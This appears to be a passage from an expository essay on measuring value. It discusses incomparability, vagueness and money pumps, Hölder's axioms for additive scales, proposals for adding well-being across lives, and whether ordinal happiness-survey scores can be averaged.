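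Many people find it incredible that there is exactly one correct way to weigh income against interesting work. Dorr and colleagues reply that if every career is either good or not good, then a single cent can make the difference between the two, and that exactly correct weights are no more incredible than this. Their reply is also a fair answer to Chang. Someone who hesitates to rank two neighbouring careers will usually also hesitate to say that one is good and the other isn't, and the second hesitation clearly comes from the vagueness of "good".

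In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use completeness to derive further controversial conclusions, and acknowledge that opponents may treat these as new reasons to reject it. Vagueness seems to be the best explanation of most hard cases, because it accounts for the small-improvement judgments without giving up natural inferences. But this explanation does not give a planner a usable ranking, because knowing that either one of two policies is better or they are equal is little help if nothing determines which of these is true.

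### Can "better than" run in a circle?

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is always transitive. Their argument compares a short period of agony with a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, then compares that pain with a still milder and much longer one, and so on. Each pain seems worse than the one before. But the series eventually reaches a very long, mild headache, which seems better than the agony. If all these judgments are right, a series of changes for the worse can end in something better than the starting point.

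A circular ranking of values, like the circle of envy among Lena, Omar and Ruth, would be a bigger problem for measurement than an incomplete ranking, because numbers ordered by "greater than" cannot represent a circle.

The usual answer is that at least one of the judgments is wrong. Dorr and colleagues observe that "the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert" sounds like a contradiction. The same inference works with an invented word. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred, whatever "glof" means. The series of pains also resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Perhaps one step in the series is not for the worse, and vagueness keeps us from telling which one. The argument would also fail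 if some neighbouring pains were incomparable, because neither would then be worse than the other.

### A set of functions in place of one

If some pairs are unranked, or we cannot justify ranking them, then no single function u into the real numbers satisfies the condition that x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). For any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so u would rank every pair. In the terms introduced earlier, an incomplete ranking has no strong homomorphism into the real numbers. This is the best argument for Lunkenheimer and colleagues' claim that values resist numerical representation, although they do not make this argument themselves.

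Unlike a single function, a set of functions can leave two options unranked. Option x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. If, in addition, at least one function gives x a higher number, x is better. For example, one function, f, might give more weight to pay, and another, g, to the freedom to choose one's own work.

| Career | f | g |
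|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 6 |
| Law with $1,000 more | 11 | 7 |
| Philosophy | 6 | 10 |

The raise makes law better, because both numbers go up. But law scores higher on f and philosophy scores higher on g, with or without the raise, so neither career is better. They aren't equally good either, since that would require equal scores on both functions. The table thus reproduces the small-improvement pattern.

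Every transitive ranking has a representation of this kind, however many gaps it has, provided that each option is at least as good as itself. For each option z, define a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1, so no function gives y a higher number than x. Conversely, if no function gives y a higher number than x, then the function for y, which gives y a 1, must also give x a 1, so x is at least as good as y.

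These ones and zeros record only the ranking. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a stronger theorem about gambles. They dropped completeness but kept the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, the usual theory of choice under risk. The main one is independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't change their ranking. Under these axioms, there is a set of functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average.

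Additive measurement is also possible when some objects can't be ranked against each other. Carlson (2011), in *Non-Archimedean extensive measurement with incomparability*, proves a counterpart of the standard theorem about additive scales that allows for such objects and for infinite differences between objects.

The disputes about parity and vagueness do not affect the arithmetic. For Broome, f and g could be two sharpenings of "better", and for Raz they could be two reasonable weightings with nothing to decide between them. The difference matters for Dorr and colleagues' principle about good careers. Suppose a career is good if it scores 7 or more. On f, the legal career with the raise is good, the philosophical career is not, and law is better, as the principle requires. On g, both are good. The principle therefore holds for each function separately, and it fails only if a career counts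 as good when it scores 7 or more on both. In that case law with the raise is good and philosophy is not, yet law is not better.

We no longer have a single total. Adding the two columns gives 16 for both law and philosophy, but the tie depends on the units. If we double f, law wins by 26 to 22, and if we double g, philosophy wins by the same margin. There may also be no best option. No career in the table is at least as good as both of the others.

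Many options can still be ranked firmly. Suppose that every $1,000 in salary adds 1 to both of law's numbers. With $5,000 more, law has 15 and 11 and is better than philosophy on both functions. With $5,000 less, it has 5 and 1 and is worse on both. Law and philosophy are unranked only when law's salary changes by less than $4,000 in either direction. Amartya Sen's partial rankings of justice also rely on the idea that a ranking can be useful without covering every pair. Even a ranking that does cover every pair may have no representation in real numbers, as some lexical priorities show.

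### Choosing when nothing is best

According to standard theory, a rational person chooses an option that is at least as good as every alternative. When some options are incomparable, there may be no such option. Andersson and Herlitz describe Sen's solution, which permits any option that isn't worse than any alternative. In the table, this rules out law without the raise and permits the other two careers.

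A stricter rule permits only options that score highest on at least one function. The two rules give the same results for the table but can differ on compromises. Suppose the choice is between plain law, philosophy and a job in legal publishing that scores 7 on both functions. Sen's rule permits publishing because law and philosophy each score 6 on one function, so neither is better than it. The stricter rule excludes publishing because it doesn't score highest on either function. If averages of these scores are meaningful, there is a good reason to prefer the stricter rule here, because tossing a coin between law and philosophy averages 8 on both functions, compared with 7 for publishing.

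Sen's rule has a more serious problem when choices come one after another. Suppose Lena is offered the legal career with the extra $1,000.

1. Someone offers to exchange it for the philosophical career. Neither is better, so she may accept.
2. The next day, someone offers to exchange the philosophical career for the legal one without the extra $1,000. Again neither is better, so she may accept.
3. She now has the legal career she started with, minus $1,000.

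If Lena received further offers at lower salaries, she could keep losing money. Philosophers call such a sequence of exchanges a money pump. The rule permits these exchanges but doesn't require them, so she doesn't have to lose anything. But it seems a good rule should not permit her to lose $1,000 for nothing.

Broome discusses several replies, using the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces in Britain. One reply is that the person does nothing wrong. People who make a choice usually form an intention and keep to it, and it is irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it. But Lena might reconsider and change her mind, so this protects her only weakly.

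Chang's view suggests that Lena could give herself a new reason to stay with philosophy by committing herself to it, which would make the second exchange a mistake. Broome objects that people often choose without committing themselves, and Chang agrees that they can drift into a choice. Another reply, based on Wlodek Rabinowicz's work, is that Lena is permitted to prefer either career but not to have circular preferences. Broome answers that circular preferences are usually forbidden because they lead to losses like hers, so this reply doesn't explain what she did wrong. If she merely changed her preference overnight, it is unclear why that should be forbidden.

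Broome prefers the explanation from vagueness, and the table shows how it works. On f, the first exchange was a mistake, because it took Lena from 11 to 6. On g, that exchange was an improvement, from 7 to 10, and the second was the mistake, because it took her from 10 to 6. She made exactly one mistake on each function, so she definitely did something wrong, although there is no answer to which exchange it was. This also suggests the practical remedy of choosing one function and keeping to it. Someone who only accepts exchanges that don't lower f can never end up with the same career for less money.

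Broome argues that Lena need not refuse an option just because it is worse than one she has already given up. Suppose that philosophy had been clearly worse than law, even law without the raise, and that Lena had foolishly accepted the first exchange. She should then go back to law and accept the loss of $1,000, because staying in philosophy would be worse. A past choice does not by itself make a later one wrong, even if the two together leave her worse off.

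Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a problem about a single choice. In a version with our two careers, a fair coin decides which of two boxes contains a contract for the legal career and which one for the philosophical career. Someone then adds $1,000 to the right-hand box. Lena knows all this but cannot look inside. Should she take the right-hand box?

A simple argument for preferring the right-hand box is that both boxes give her an even chance of either career, and the right-hand box also gives her $1,000. But there is also an argument that she need not prefer it. Depending on how the coin fell, she is choosing either between philosophy with $1,000 and law, or between law with $1,000 and philosophy, and in both cases neither option is better. So she knows that, whichever way the coin fell, she would have no reason to prefer the right-hand box if she could see inside.

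Hare's title gives his answer, and the set of functions supports it. Assume that the $1,000 also adds 1 to both of philosophy's numbers, and that averages of f and g are meaningful. If philosophy is in the right-hand box, Lena loses 3 on f and gains 5 on g by taking that box. If law is there, she gains 5 on f and loses 3 on g. Her average gain is 1 on each function. The mistake in the second argument is to treat two incomparable pairs as ties. Two ties would average out to a tie, but here each function has equal chances of a loss of 3 and a gain of 5.

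## What it would take to add amounts of value

Even with a complete ranking of careers or lives, we would not know how to add their values. We would also need a way of combining things, like laying rods end to end, and the combinations would have to fit the ranking. Measurement theorists have set out the exact requirements for an additive scale in five axioms, which are easy to accept for rods and much harder to accept for well-being or envy.

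### The axioms and the theorem

The notation a ≽ b means that rod a is at least as long as rod b, a ≻ b means that a is longer, and a ~ b means that the two are equally long. As before, a ○ b is the two rods laid end to end, and na is n perfect copies of a laid end to end. Nebel states the axioms as follows, for all rods a, b, c and d.

| Axiom | In symbols | For rods |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c | "At least as long as" carries over from one pair to the next |
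| Completeness | a ≽ b or b ≽ a | Any two rods have a ranking |
| Weak associativity | a ○ (b ○ c) ~ (a ○ b) ○ c | It makes no difference which join comes first |
| Independence | a ≽ b exactly when a ○ c ≽ b ○ c, and exactly when c ○ a ≽ c ○ b | Adding the same rod to both, at either end, never changes which is longer |
| Archimedean | If a ≻ b, then na ○ c ≽ nb ○ d for some whole number n | Enough copies of a small difference make up for any large one |

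To illustrate the last axiom, suppose a is a millimetre longer than b, c is a metre long and d is a kilometre long. Then d is 999 metres longer than c, so 999,000 copies of a laid end to end with c are as long as 999,000 copies of b laid end to end with d.

A structure that satisfies all five axioms is called an extensive structure. Every extensive structure has a function u into the real numbers that meets the two conditions for a good measure of length: a ≽ b exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b), and u(a ○ b) = u(a) + u(b).

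Conversely, if such a function exists, all five axioms are true. Independence, for example, is true because adding u(c) to both sides of u(a) ≥ u(b) never changes which side is greater. So anyone who adds amounts of something in this sense is committed to all five axioms. Any two such functions differ only by a positive factor, so only the unit is open to choice. In *Measurement*, Narens and Luce (1986) credit Roberts and Luce with finding necessary and sufficient conditions in 1968.

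The main idea goes back to a 1901 paper by the German mathematician Otto Hölder, which showed how real numbers can measure magnitudes. Michell and Ernst (1996) translate it in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*. Hölder assumed more than the modern theorem requires, including that magnitudes have no gaps between them, and derived the Archimedean property from these assumptions. According to Michell's introduction, what is now called Hölder's theorem appears in the paper only by implication, in the footnotes. Hölder knew that magnitudes could lack the Archimedean property. *Geometry and Measurement in Otto Hölder’s Epistemology*, by Cantù, notes that Hölder constructed a continuum with infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Such cases need an ordered field larger than the real numbers, like the one *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected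 Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) uses for preferences.

### How counting copies produces a number

Hölder's construction compares copies of a rod, *a*, with copies of a unit rod. Suppose the unit rod is 1 metre long and *a* is as long as the diagonal of a square with 1-metre sides.

| Copies of a | Longer than | Shorter than | So the length of a is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 metre | 2 metres | 1 and 2 |
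| 10 | 14 metres | 15 metres | 1.4 and 1.5 |
| 100 | 141 metres | 142 metres | 1.41 and 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 metres | 1,415 metres | 1.414 and 1.415 |

A fraction m/n belongs to the lower group if n copies of a are longer than m metres, and to the upper group otherwise. Exactly one real number lies at the boundary between the groups, and here it is √2. The table could go on for ever, because no number of copies of a is exactly a whole number of metres long. If five copies of another rod were exactly 7 metres long, that rod's number would be 7/5.

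The Archimedean axiom ensures that neither group is empty, because enough metres together are always longer than the rod, and enough copies of the rod are always longer than a metre. Independence keeps the comparisons consistent. For instance, if 10 copies of the rod are longer than 14 metres, then 100 copies are longer than 140 metres.

Counting also shows why the numbers add. Suppose a is between 1,414 and 1,415 millimetres long, and a second rod, b, is between 732 and 733. Laid end to end, the two are between 2,146 and 2,148 millimetres long, and smaller units narrow this range down to the sum of the two lengths. The reasoning is the same whichever rod comes first, so a ○ b and b ○ a must be equally long. Hölder proved in this way that order never matters, without assuming it.

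Luce and Suppes point out that the centimetre marks on a ruler already record the copies of a unit, so in practice nobody has to lay out a thousand rods.

### Why choosing a zero is not enough

An extensive structure also determines where zero is. The scale assigns 0 to all things, and only those things, that make no difference when combined with anything else. A point with no length would be an example among rods.

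With an interval scale, by contrast, someone has to choose the zero. Suppose well-being can be measured only on an interval scale, and one population has two people at level 5 while another has three people at level 4. The totals are 10 and 12, so the larger population seems to have more well-being. If we move the zero up by 3, the levels become 2 and 1, the totals become 4 and 3, and the smaller population seems to have more.

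The problem disappears if the same people exist in both outcomes, since moving the zero point then changes both totals by the same amount. But Nebel points out that in this case we are adding up people's gains and losses, not their well-being.

Philosophers and economists have proposed several zeros for comparing populations of different sizes. One is the value of never existing, and another is the value of a life that makes the world neither better nor worse. Others are the level that lives approach as they get shorter, and the worst life in any of the outcomes under consideration. Nebel objects that we would still need a reason to think that lives at the chosen level contain no well-being. The zero on a scale doesn't always mark the absence of a quantity, as with ice at 0 °C, which still contains heat.

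Doing without a zero also causes a problem. Suppose we require that the ranking of populations never depend on the choice of zero or unit. Given some modest further assumptions, adding a person then makes things better exactly when that person's well-being is above the average. So if everyone were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement. Nebel finds this unacceptable, and concludes that we must either find a ratio scale of well-being or let the ranking depend on more than the scale can justify. This is a good reason to look for a way of combining well-being that satisfies the axioms.

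### Operations made to order

Finding some operation that satisfies the axioms is too easy. Nebel cites the philosopher Carl Hempel, who suggested in 1952 that any quantity could count as additive if we were free to invent the operation. If the envy survey had no upper limit on its scores, and Lena scored 3 and Omar scored 5, we could define "Lena ○ Omar" as some person who scores 8. All five axioms would hold as long as somebody had each score we needed. But this operation only picks out a third person, without combining Lena's envy with Omar's.

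The operation therefore has to be natural. Nebel leaves the meaning of "natural" vague, but one useful sign is that the operation can be carried out before anything is measured. A carpenter can lay two rods end to end and then measure their combined length, but nobody could find "Lena ○ Omar" without first knowing the scores.

A quantity can also have more than one natural operation. For example, we can combine two rods by placing them at right angles and taking a third rod that just reaches from one free end to the other. This operation also satisfies the axioms, but its additive scale is the square of the length in metres, like the squared strengths in the earlier example of Lena's envy. So someone who speaks of "the sum" of two people's well-being has to show that an operation exists and specify which one they mean.

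### Joining stretches of life

Nebel examines four ways of combining well-being. One is to join stretches of life end to end, as the first five minutes of a life and the next ten make up its first fifteen. Some stretches, such as Joan of Arc's last moments and a musician's childhood, could hardly follow one another, so we replace them with others that are just as good for the person who lives them. The sum of your well-being and mine is then the value of a single life in which a stretch as good as your whole life is followed by one as good as mine. Zero is the value of a stretch that makes no life better or worse when we add it.

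Independence is hard to accept here. Suppose that Lena spends ten years training as an astronaut, and that ten years without that ambition would have been just as good for her. Either way, she flies into space the following year and is delighted. Independence implies that the two eleven-year periods are equally good, but many people would think the flight is worth more if she has worked towards it for ten years. Many people also think that order matters, and that a life that improves is better than one that declines. An additive scale cannot reflect this, because order makes no difference to a sum.

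If the year of the flight counts as a different, better year when it fulfils an ambition, then a year's value depends on the years before it, and we can no longer give each year a number of its own.

The Archimedean axiom is also controversial, because it implies that a long enough series of barely good moments is better than any wonderful life. But adding amounts of value has implausible implications even without this axiom. Suppose that a wonderful life is better than any number of barely good moments, and divide it into a billion equally good pieces. If a million barely good moments were at least as good as one piece, then by independence a million billion of them would be at least as good as the whole life. So every piece, however short, would have to be better than any number of barely good moments, which is hard to believe when a piece lasts only a couple of seconds.

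This way of adding grew out of a method for measuring one person's pleasure and pain. It suits people who think that how good a life is depends only on how good each moment is, considered separately, but those who care about achievement or about how a life develops have reason to reject it. As Nebel observes, it is also odd that adding well-being across people should depend on whether well-being adds up within a single life.

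### Putting populations side by side

The most obvious way to combine lives is to put two groups of people together. If the groups share members, we first replace one group with different people whose lives are just as good. What this operation achieves depends on the relation we want the numbers to represent.

If a ≽ b means that population a is at least as good as population b, then zero is the value of a life whose addition makes no population better or worse. The axioms hold only if the goodness of a population is the sum of the goodness of its lives. On this view, called totalism, one population is better than another exactly when its total well-being is greater. Egalitarians reject totalism, and with it independence. For example, an egalitarian might subtract the gap between the best-off and worst-off person from the total.

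| | One person at 10 | Two people at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 10 − 0 = 10 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| With two more people at 4 | 18 − 6 = 12 | 16 − 0 = 16 |

Adding the same two people to both populations changes which population ranks higher. Many egalitarians say they care about total well-being as well as equality, so they need a definition of the total that does not assume totalism.

The relation a ≽ b could mean that population a contains at least as much well-being as population b, with zero being a life that adds nothing to this amount. Derek Parfit compared such totals to the mass of milk in a vast heap of bottles, each with a single drop in it. But this relation comes close to assuming what we wanted to explain. Nebel points out that no heap of talc, however large, contains as much hardness as a diamond, and no heap of feathers contains as much density as an anvil. Milk adds up because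 we can pour it all into one tank. Someone who doubts that well-being is like milk will also doubt that populations contain amounts of it.

Or a ≽ b could mean that the lives in a are at least as good for the people who live them as the lives in b are for theirs. If every life in a is better than every life in b, a seems better in this sense, however many people b contains. But on an additive scale, a large enough b would get a higher number than a, provided its lives had positive numbers. And if two equally good lives are together just as good for those who live them as one of them is, every life must get the number 0, for the same reason that every strength of envy did when envying two people was no stronger than envying one. Adding more people with good lives does not make any of their lives better, so goodness in this sense is unlikely to increase with the number of people.

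### Living one life after another

Nebel's third proposal is to combine whole lives by supposing that one person lives them one after another. For example, you might live Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's, without remembering the earlier life or expecting the later one. The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed a similar thought experiment in 1946, asking which of two outcomes you would prefer if you had to live everyone's life in turn. The sum of well-being in a world would be the value of living all its lives in sequence, and a life with zero well-being would be one that makes no sequence better or worse when added to it.

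This proposal allows the shape of a life to matter, because it does not divide lives into parts. But it is doubtful that a person could live one life and then another. If surviving requires some psychological connection with your earlier self, you could not go on to live Napoleon's life with no memory of your own. If a person is essentially a particular human organism, a second life may be impossible too. Whether well-being adds up would then depend on a disputed theory of personal identity.

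Independence is questionable here too. Suppose your life is good and a very different life would be equally good. You might prefer to live your own life and then the different one, rather than your own twice. Independence rules out this preference, because it implies that replacing one life with an equally good one can't change the value of a sequence. The scale also implies that living a good life a thousand times in a row is a thousand times as good as living it once.

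The shape of the sequence may matter as well. In Nebel's example, someone works all their life for justice and is then reborn as a despicable person who ruins everything they achieved. This seems worse than doing great injustice in one life and making up for it in the next, even if the individual lives are equally good.

All the proposals so far share the further assumption that a life keeps its value whatever other lives come before, after or alongside it. This is false if people harm their ancestors by defaming them, or if people benefit when a project they joined succeeds after their death.

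### Joining facts about a person

Nebel's last proposal combines propositions, which are roughly the possible facts that a "that" clause expresses. It may be good for you that you are happy now. If so, it is also good for you that you are happy now and there are at least seven giraffes, but only because you are happy. The proposal assumes each person has a set of basic propositions, which are good or bad for that person in the most fundamental way, and it combines these with "and".

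Joining two states of affairs with "and" does not always add their values. "You are happy and you are happy" is no better for you than "you are happy". A combination may also have a value that its parts lack. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore called such a combination an organic unity. Suppose that a happy childhood is worth 10 to you and a sad adulthood −4. The two together may be worth less than 6, because it is also bad for you that your life got worse.

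Nebel's solution, based on work by Sven Danielsson, is to list the decline as a separate basic proposition, worth perhaps −3. We then look for three other propositions that are worth 10, −4 and −3 but create no further goods or evils when joined. Your life is worth as much as these three together, which is 3. To add the well-being of different people, we find propositions about a single person that match everyone's goods and evils and do not interact. Zero is a level that changes nothing when joined to another, such as the level of a person whose life contains nothing good or bad.

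Independence is much more plausible here, because the method lists every interaction before adding. But the substitutes may not exist. For a world of eight billion people, there would have to be one possible person for whom billions of separate goods, as valuable as everyone's actual goods, do not affect one another. If the most important thing in a life is how its parts fit together, it is hard to see what the substitutes could be. In the extreme case, the only propositions that are basically good or bad for someone describe whole possible worlds. Two different worlds cannot both be actual, so no two of these propositions can be combined. But if the basic propositions are too general, infinitely many of them may be true of one person.

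So this proposal requires a person's good to divide into a finite number of separable items. *Well-being, Ill-being, and everything in between* (2025) argues that theories with one basic good have a clear advantage in explaining how well-being comes in amounts, although existing theories of this kind have other problems. Theories with several goods also have to explain how those goods combine into a single quantity.

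Nebel is undecided about whether amounts of well-being can be added. The answer depends on what is good for people. If only pleasure and pain matter, and each moment counts separately, joining stretches of life may well satisfy the axioms. If achievement, variety or equality matters in its own right, that operation or another may violate them. Additivity is therefore a substantive claim about what is good. It would be trivial only if any invented operation were acceptable, and impossible only if every natural operation failed, which nobody has shown.

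### Three ways of adding envy

We can apply the same test to envy. Suppes and Zinnes wrote in 1963 that psychologists had found almost no additive operations, so an obvious one for envy would be surprising. But there are at least three candidates, and they differ in how far evidence could settle whether they are additive.

Lena may envy two people at once. Here the operation is thinking of both together, the ranking is by how strongly she envies them, and the zero is a person she does not envy. Suppose she envies Omar for his promotion more than she envies Ruth for her house. Independence then requires that she envy Omar and Sam together more than Ruth and Sam together, whoever Sam is. This is plausible if Sam's good fortune is unrelated to theirs. But if Sam has been promoted too, Omar's promotion may add little to her envy, while Ruth's house adds as much as before. Her ranking would then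 reverse, and no additive scale would fit it.

A researcher could test this by describing to Lena two pairs of people with one person in common and asking which pair makes her more envious. The researcher would then replace the common person in both pairs and see whether her answer changes. Some of her answers would change even when the question didn't, so the researcher would also need to repeat the questions. If her answers reversed much more often when the common person changed than when a question was repeated, that would be evidence against independence.

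Passing this test would not establish additivity, because averages pass it too. Narens and Luce give the example of mixing gases of different temperatures in fixed proportions. If one gas is hotter than another, it is still hotter after we mix each with an equal amount of a third gas, so independence holds. But weak associativity fails. With three gases at 80, 40 and 0 degrees, mixing the first two equally gives 60 degrees, and mixing the result equally with the third gives 30. Starting with the last two gives 20 degrees, and mixing the result equally with the first gives 50.

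The researcher should also check whether Lena's envy ever falls when she thinks of a mildly enviable colleague as well as Omar. On an additive scale where zero means no envy, adding someone she envies a little can't lower the total. If her envy did fall, it would resemble temperature, which drops when something cooler is mixed in.

The Archimedean axiom is harder to check, and Luce and Suppes describe it as not directly testable. If Lena's mild envy of 50 people is weaker than her fierce envy of one, 51 might still be enough. She also cannot keep that many people in mind. These difficulties need not rule out addition, since rods have a similar problem. Narens and Luce note that rods combine properly only on a flat platform, which has to end somewhere, and that a version of the theory covers operations with such limits.

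Lena may also feel envy on two occasions. The operation is then to have one episode after the other, and the zero is a period without envy. An additive scale would settle the earlier question of whether her mild daily envy amounts to more than Omar's fierce envy twice a year. The second episode may be weaker than the first because people get used to envy. This is not a counterexample to additivity if we define episodes by how strong they feel at the time, because a weaker episode gets a lower number.

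A better objection is that if "more envy" means more as Lena remembers it, her worst day alone may decide the ranking. The researcher could ask her to record each episode as it happens and later to compare whole weeks. Suppose she ranks one week above another when they differ only on Monday. If changing the other six days in the same way in both weeks reverses her ranking, her judgments violate independence. No sum of daily amounts could then match her ranking, even if the strength of each episode had a good scale. The researcher could still multiply each episode's strength by its duration and add the results, but would need a reason to call the total Lena's amount of envy when she ranks the weeks differently.

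Adding envy felt by two different people is the hardest case to test, because nobody feels both Lena's envy and Omar's. There is therefore no combined feeling to compare with others. Independence still sounds plausible, since replacing Omar with someone more envious should increase the envy in the office whatever Lena feels. But saying that one office "contains" more envy than another already assumes that envy can be added, like milk, and not only ranked, like hardness.

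The researcher could instead compare the effects of envy, such as the number of quarrels in each office, but the total would then measure conflict rather than envy. Independence might also fail, because two people who envy each other may quarrel more than two people who each envy a stranger.

An ethicist could instead rank the offices by how bad their envy is, and claim that the same envy in two people is twice as bad as in one. Someone who thinks that envy is worse when one person bears it alone would disagree. A survey could show how many people hold each view, but not which view is right.

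## Scores that only rank, and how differences and gambles give more

Most scores for envy or well-being have no operation that adds them the way laying rods end to end adds lengths, and many record only an order. Adding scores that record only an order gives arbitrary results. Suppose a company is choosing between two plans for its two shops and wants to compare total profits, but can't forecast them. A manager instead gives each shop a score under each plan that rises with its expected profit, then adds up the scores, as managers often do. Suppose each score happens to be the square root of the shop's profit in millions of euros.

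| Plan | Profits | Total profit | Scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 9 | 10 | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 and 5 | 9 | 2 and 2.24 | 4.24 |

The scores put the four profit figures in the right order, but they favour the wrong plan. The manager has added up arbitrary increasing functions of profit instead of the profits themselves. An accountant could find the mistake by adding the profits in euros. If the scores stand for envy or staff morale, there may be no correct total to compare them with.

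Some conclusions hold however we relabel the scores, as long as we keep their order. If one plan scores at least as high as another on every criterion and higher on at least one, it always ranks above the other. When all the scores come from a single scale, we can also sort each plan's scores before comparing them. A plan with scores of 4 and 9 then always ranks above a plan with 8 and 3, because 9 is higher than 8 and 4 is higher than 3.

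### Averages in happiness surveys

Researchers who study happiness routinely average answers that may be only ordinal. According to Fabian et al. (2024), Liddell and Kruschke reviewed three leading psychology journals in 2018 and found that every paper using this type of ordinal answer analysed it with methods suited only to interval data.

The earlier example of two offices shows when relabelling can reverse a comparison of averages. People in the first office rated their envy 1 and 5, and people in the second rated theirs 2 and 3. A group's average is the lowest label plus an amount for each step up the scale, which is the size of the step multiplied by the share of the group above it.

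| Step | Share of first office above it | Share of second office above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 to 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 to 5 | 50% | 0% |

The first office has the higher average unless the step from 1 to 2 is at least as large as the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 combined. If one office had a larger share of its scores above every step, no relabelling could reverse the result. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, use a general version of this rule to test published research on well-being.

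The rule assumes that everyone who gives the same answer feels the same. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, drop this assumption and argue that surveys almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Economists often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, but the ranking can still depend on the scale. Suppose group A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Replacing every level of happiness h with e^h keeps everyone in the same order. The average of e^h is e raised to the mean plus half the variance, so it is e^5.5 (about 245) for A and e^6 (about 403) for B. Group B now has the higher average because the new scale gives great weight to its happiest members.

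If the group with the higher mean also has the greater spread, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking instead. So the bell-curve assumption guarantees the ranking only when the two spreads are exactly equal, and we can't establish that from a sample.

Bond and Lang reversed nine prominent findings in this way, including results about marriage, children and disability. One was the Easterlin paradox in the United States, where average happiness did not rise as the country grew richer. In their empirical appendix, higher national income went with a slightly lower mean but also a smaller spread. If differences among unhappy people are large enough, the smaller spread outweighs the lower mean, and growth has made Americans happier on average. On their measure of stretching, where 0 leaves the bell curve as it is, the relation between income and average happiness turned positive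 at about 0.68, but it took much more stretching, 2.25, to make it statistically significant at the 5% level.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predict what they do. They used surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia that followed the same people for decades, with about 700,000 observations. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of variables that included income, education and family circumstances. Some margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other variables 8.9%.

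The chance of leaving also fell roughly in a straight line as satisfaction rose. The straight line is weaker evidence for equal steps than it seems, because it combines two unknown relations, one between feelings and ratings and one between feelings and actions. If ratings compress strong dissatisfaction and strongly dissatisfied people are slow to leave, the two curves could cancel out and produce a straight line. The results show that the ratings are far from random, but a purely ordinal score could also predict departures.

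### How much relabelling is plausible

Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how unevenly people space the answers. Their index is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. For the two offices, the least uneven spacing that produces a tie has steps in the ratio 4:3:2:2 and an index of 0.17.

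In April 2026, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to arrange the eleven answers on a line, using sliders that started in random positions, so that the distances matched what they had meant. After excluding people who failed the checks and correcting for those who barely moved the sliders, the average index was also 0.17. About 36% of the remaining respondents said they had wanted equal steps, and few had an index above 0.5. In a 2025 survey, Correa Mackliff asked 508 people in Britain how large each gap seemed, and their answers give an average index of 0.12. By this standard, the claim that the first office is more envious on average is fragile.

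Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of them, but relabellings with an index between 0.15 and 0.20 could reverse only about 25%. Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers did not print. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

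The sizes of effects are much less certain. In data on 1.2 million Americans, treating the steps on the satisfaction scale as equal implies that an unemployed person with a median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. Relabellings with an index of up to 0.20 give figures from $186,000 to $312,000. The surveys are therefore good evidence that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but they don't reliably show how much money would compensate them.

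This research also leaves open whether your 6 means the same as mine. In Bond and Lang's data, some questions had enough possible answers to test whether different groups used them in the same way, and all of those questions failed the test. If men report being happier than women on a question with only three answers, the responses can't show whether men are happier or have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

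Some comparisons hold even if the steps on a scale are far from equal. Larroulet Philippi (2023), in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, works out how uneven the steps would have to be for several comparisons to fail. In Richard Easterlin's original 1974 data, the richest group is happier on average than the second richest unless the lower of the scale's two steps is at least eight times as large as the upper one. A comparison of life satisfaction in Denmark and Britain holds unless the bottom three steps are 86 times as large as the top seven, and few people would believe that steps are that uneven.

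Larroulet Philippi makes the same point about pain. Two patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy. One had a total of 68.1 and a peak of 8, and the other had a total of 27.2 and a peak of 9. If the step from 8 to 9 were ten times as large as the others, the second total would rise only to 36.2, still far below the first. Many scales therefore lie between ordinal and interval, and whether we may average them depends on how close the comparison is.

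### Ranking differences

People in the slider task had to compare differences, for example by judging whether the step from 3 to 4 is larger than the step from 7 to 8. If people can rank differences consistently, we can build an interval scale without combining any objects.

If Lena can say which of two moves between jobs would be the greater improvement, we want a function u such that moving from job a to job b is at least as great an improvement as moving from c to d exactly when u(b) − u(a) ≥ u(d) − u(c). We give her worst job 0 and her best job 1. A job gets ½ if moving to it from the worst job and moving from it to the best job are equal improvements. The jobs halfway between that job and the worst and best jobs get ¼ and ¾, and further halving places every other job as precisely as we like. We were free to choose only the numbers for the worst and best jobs, so the result is an interval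 scale.

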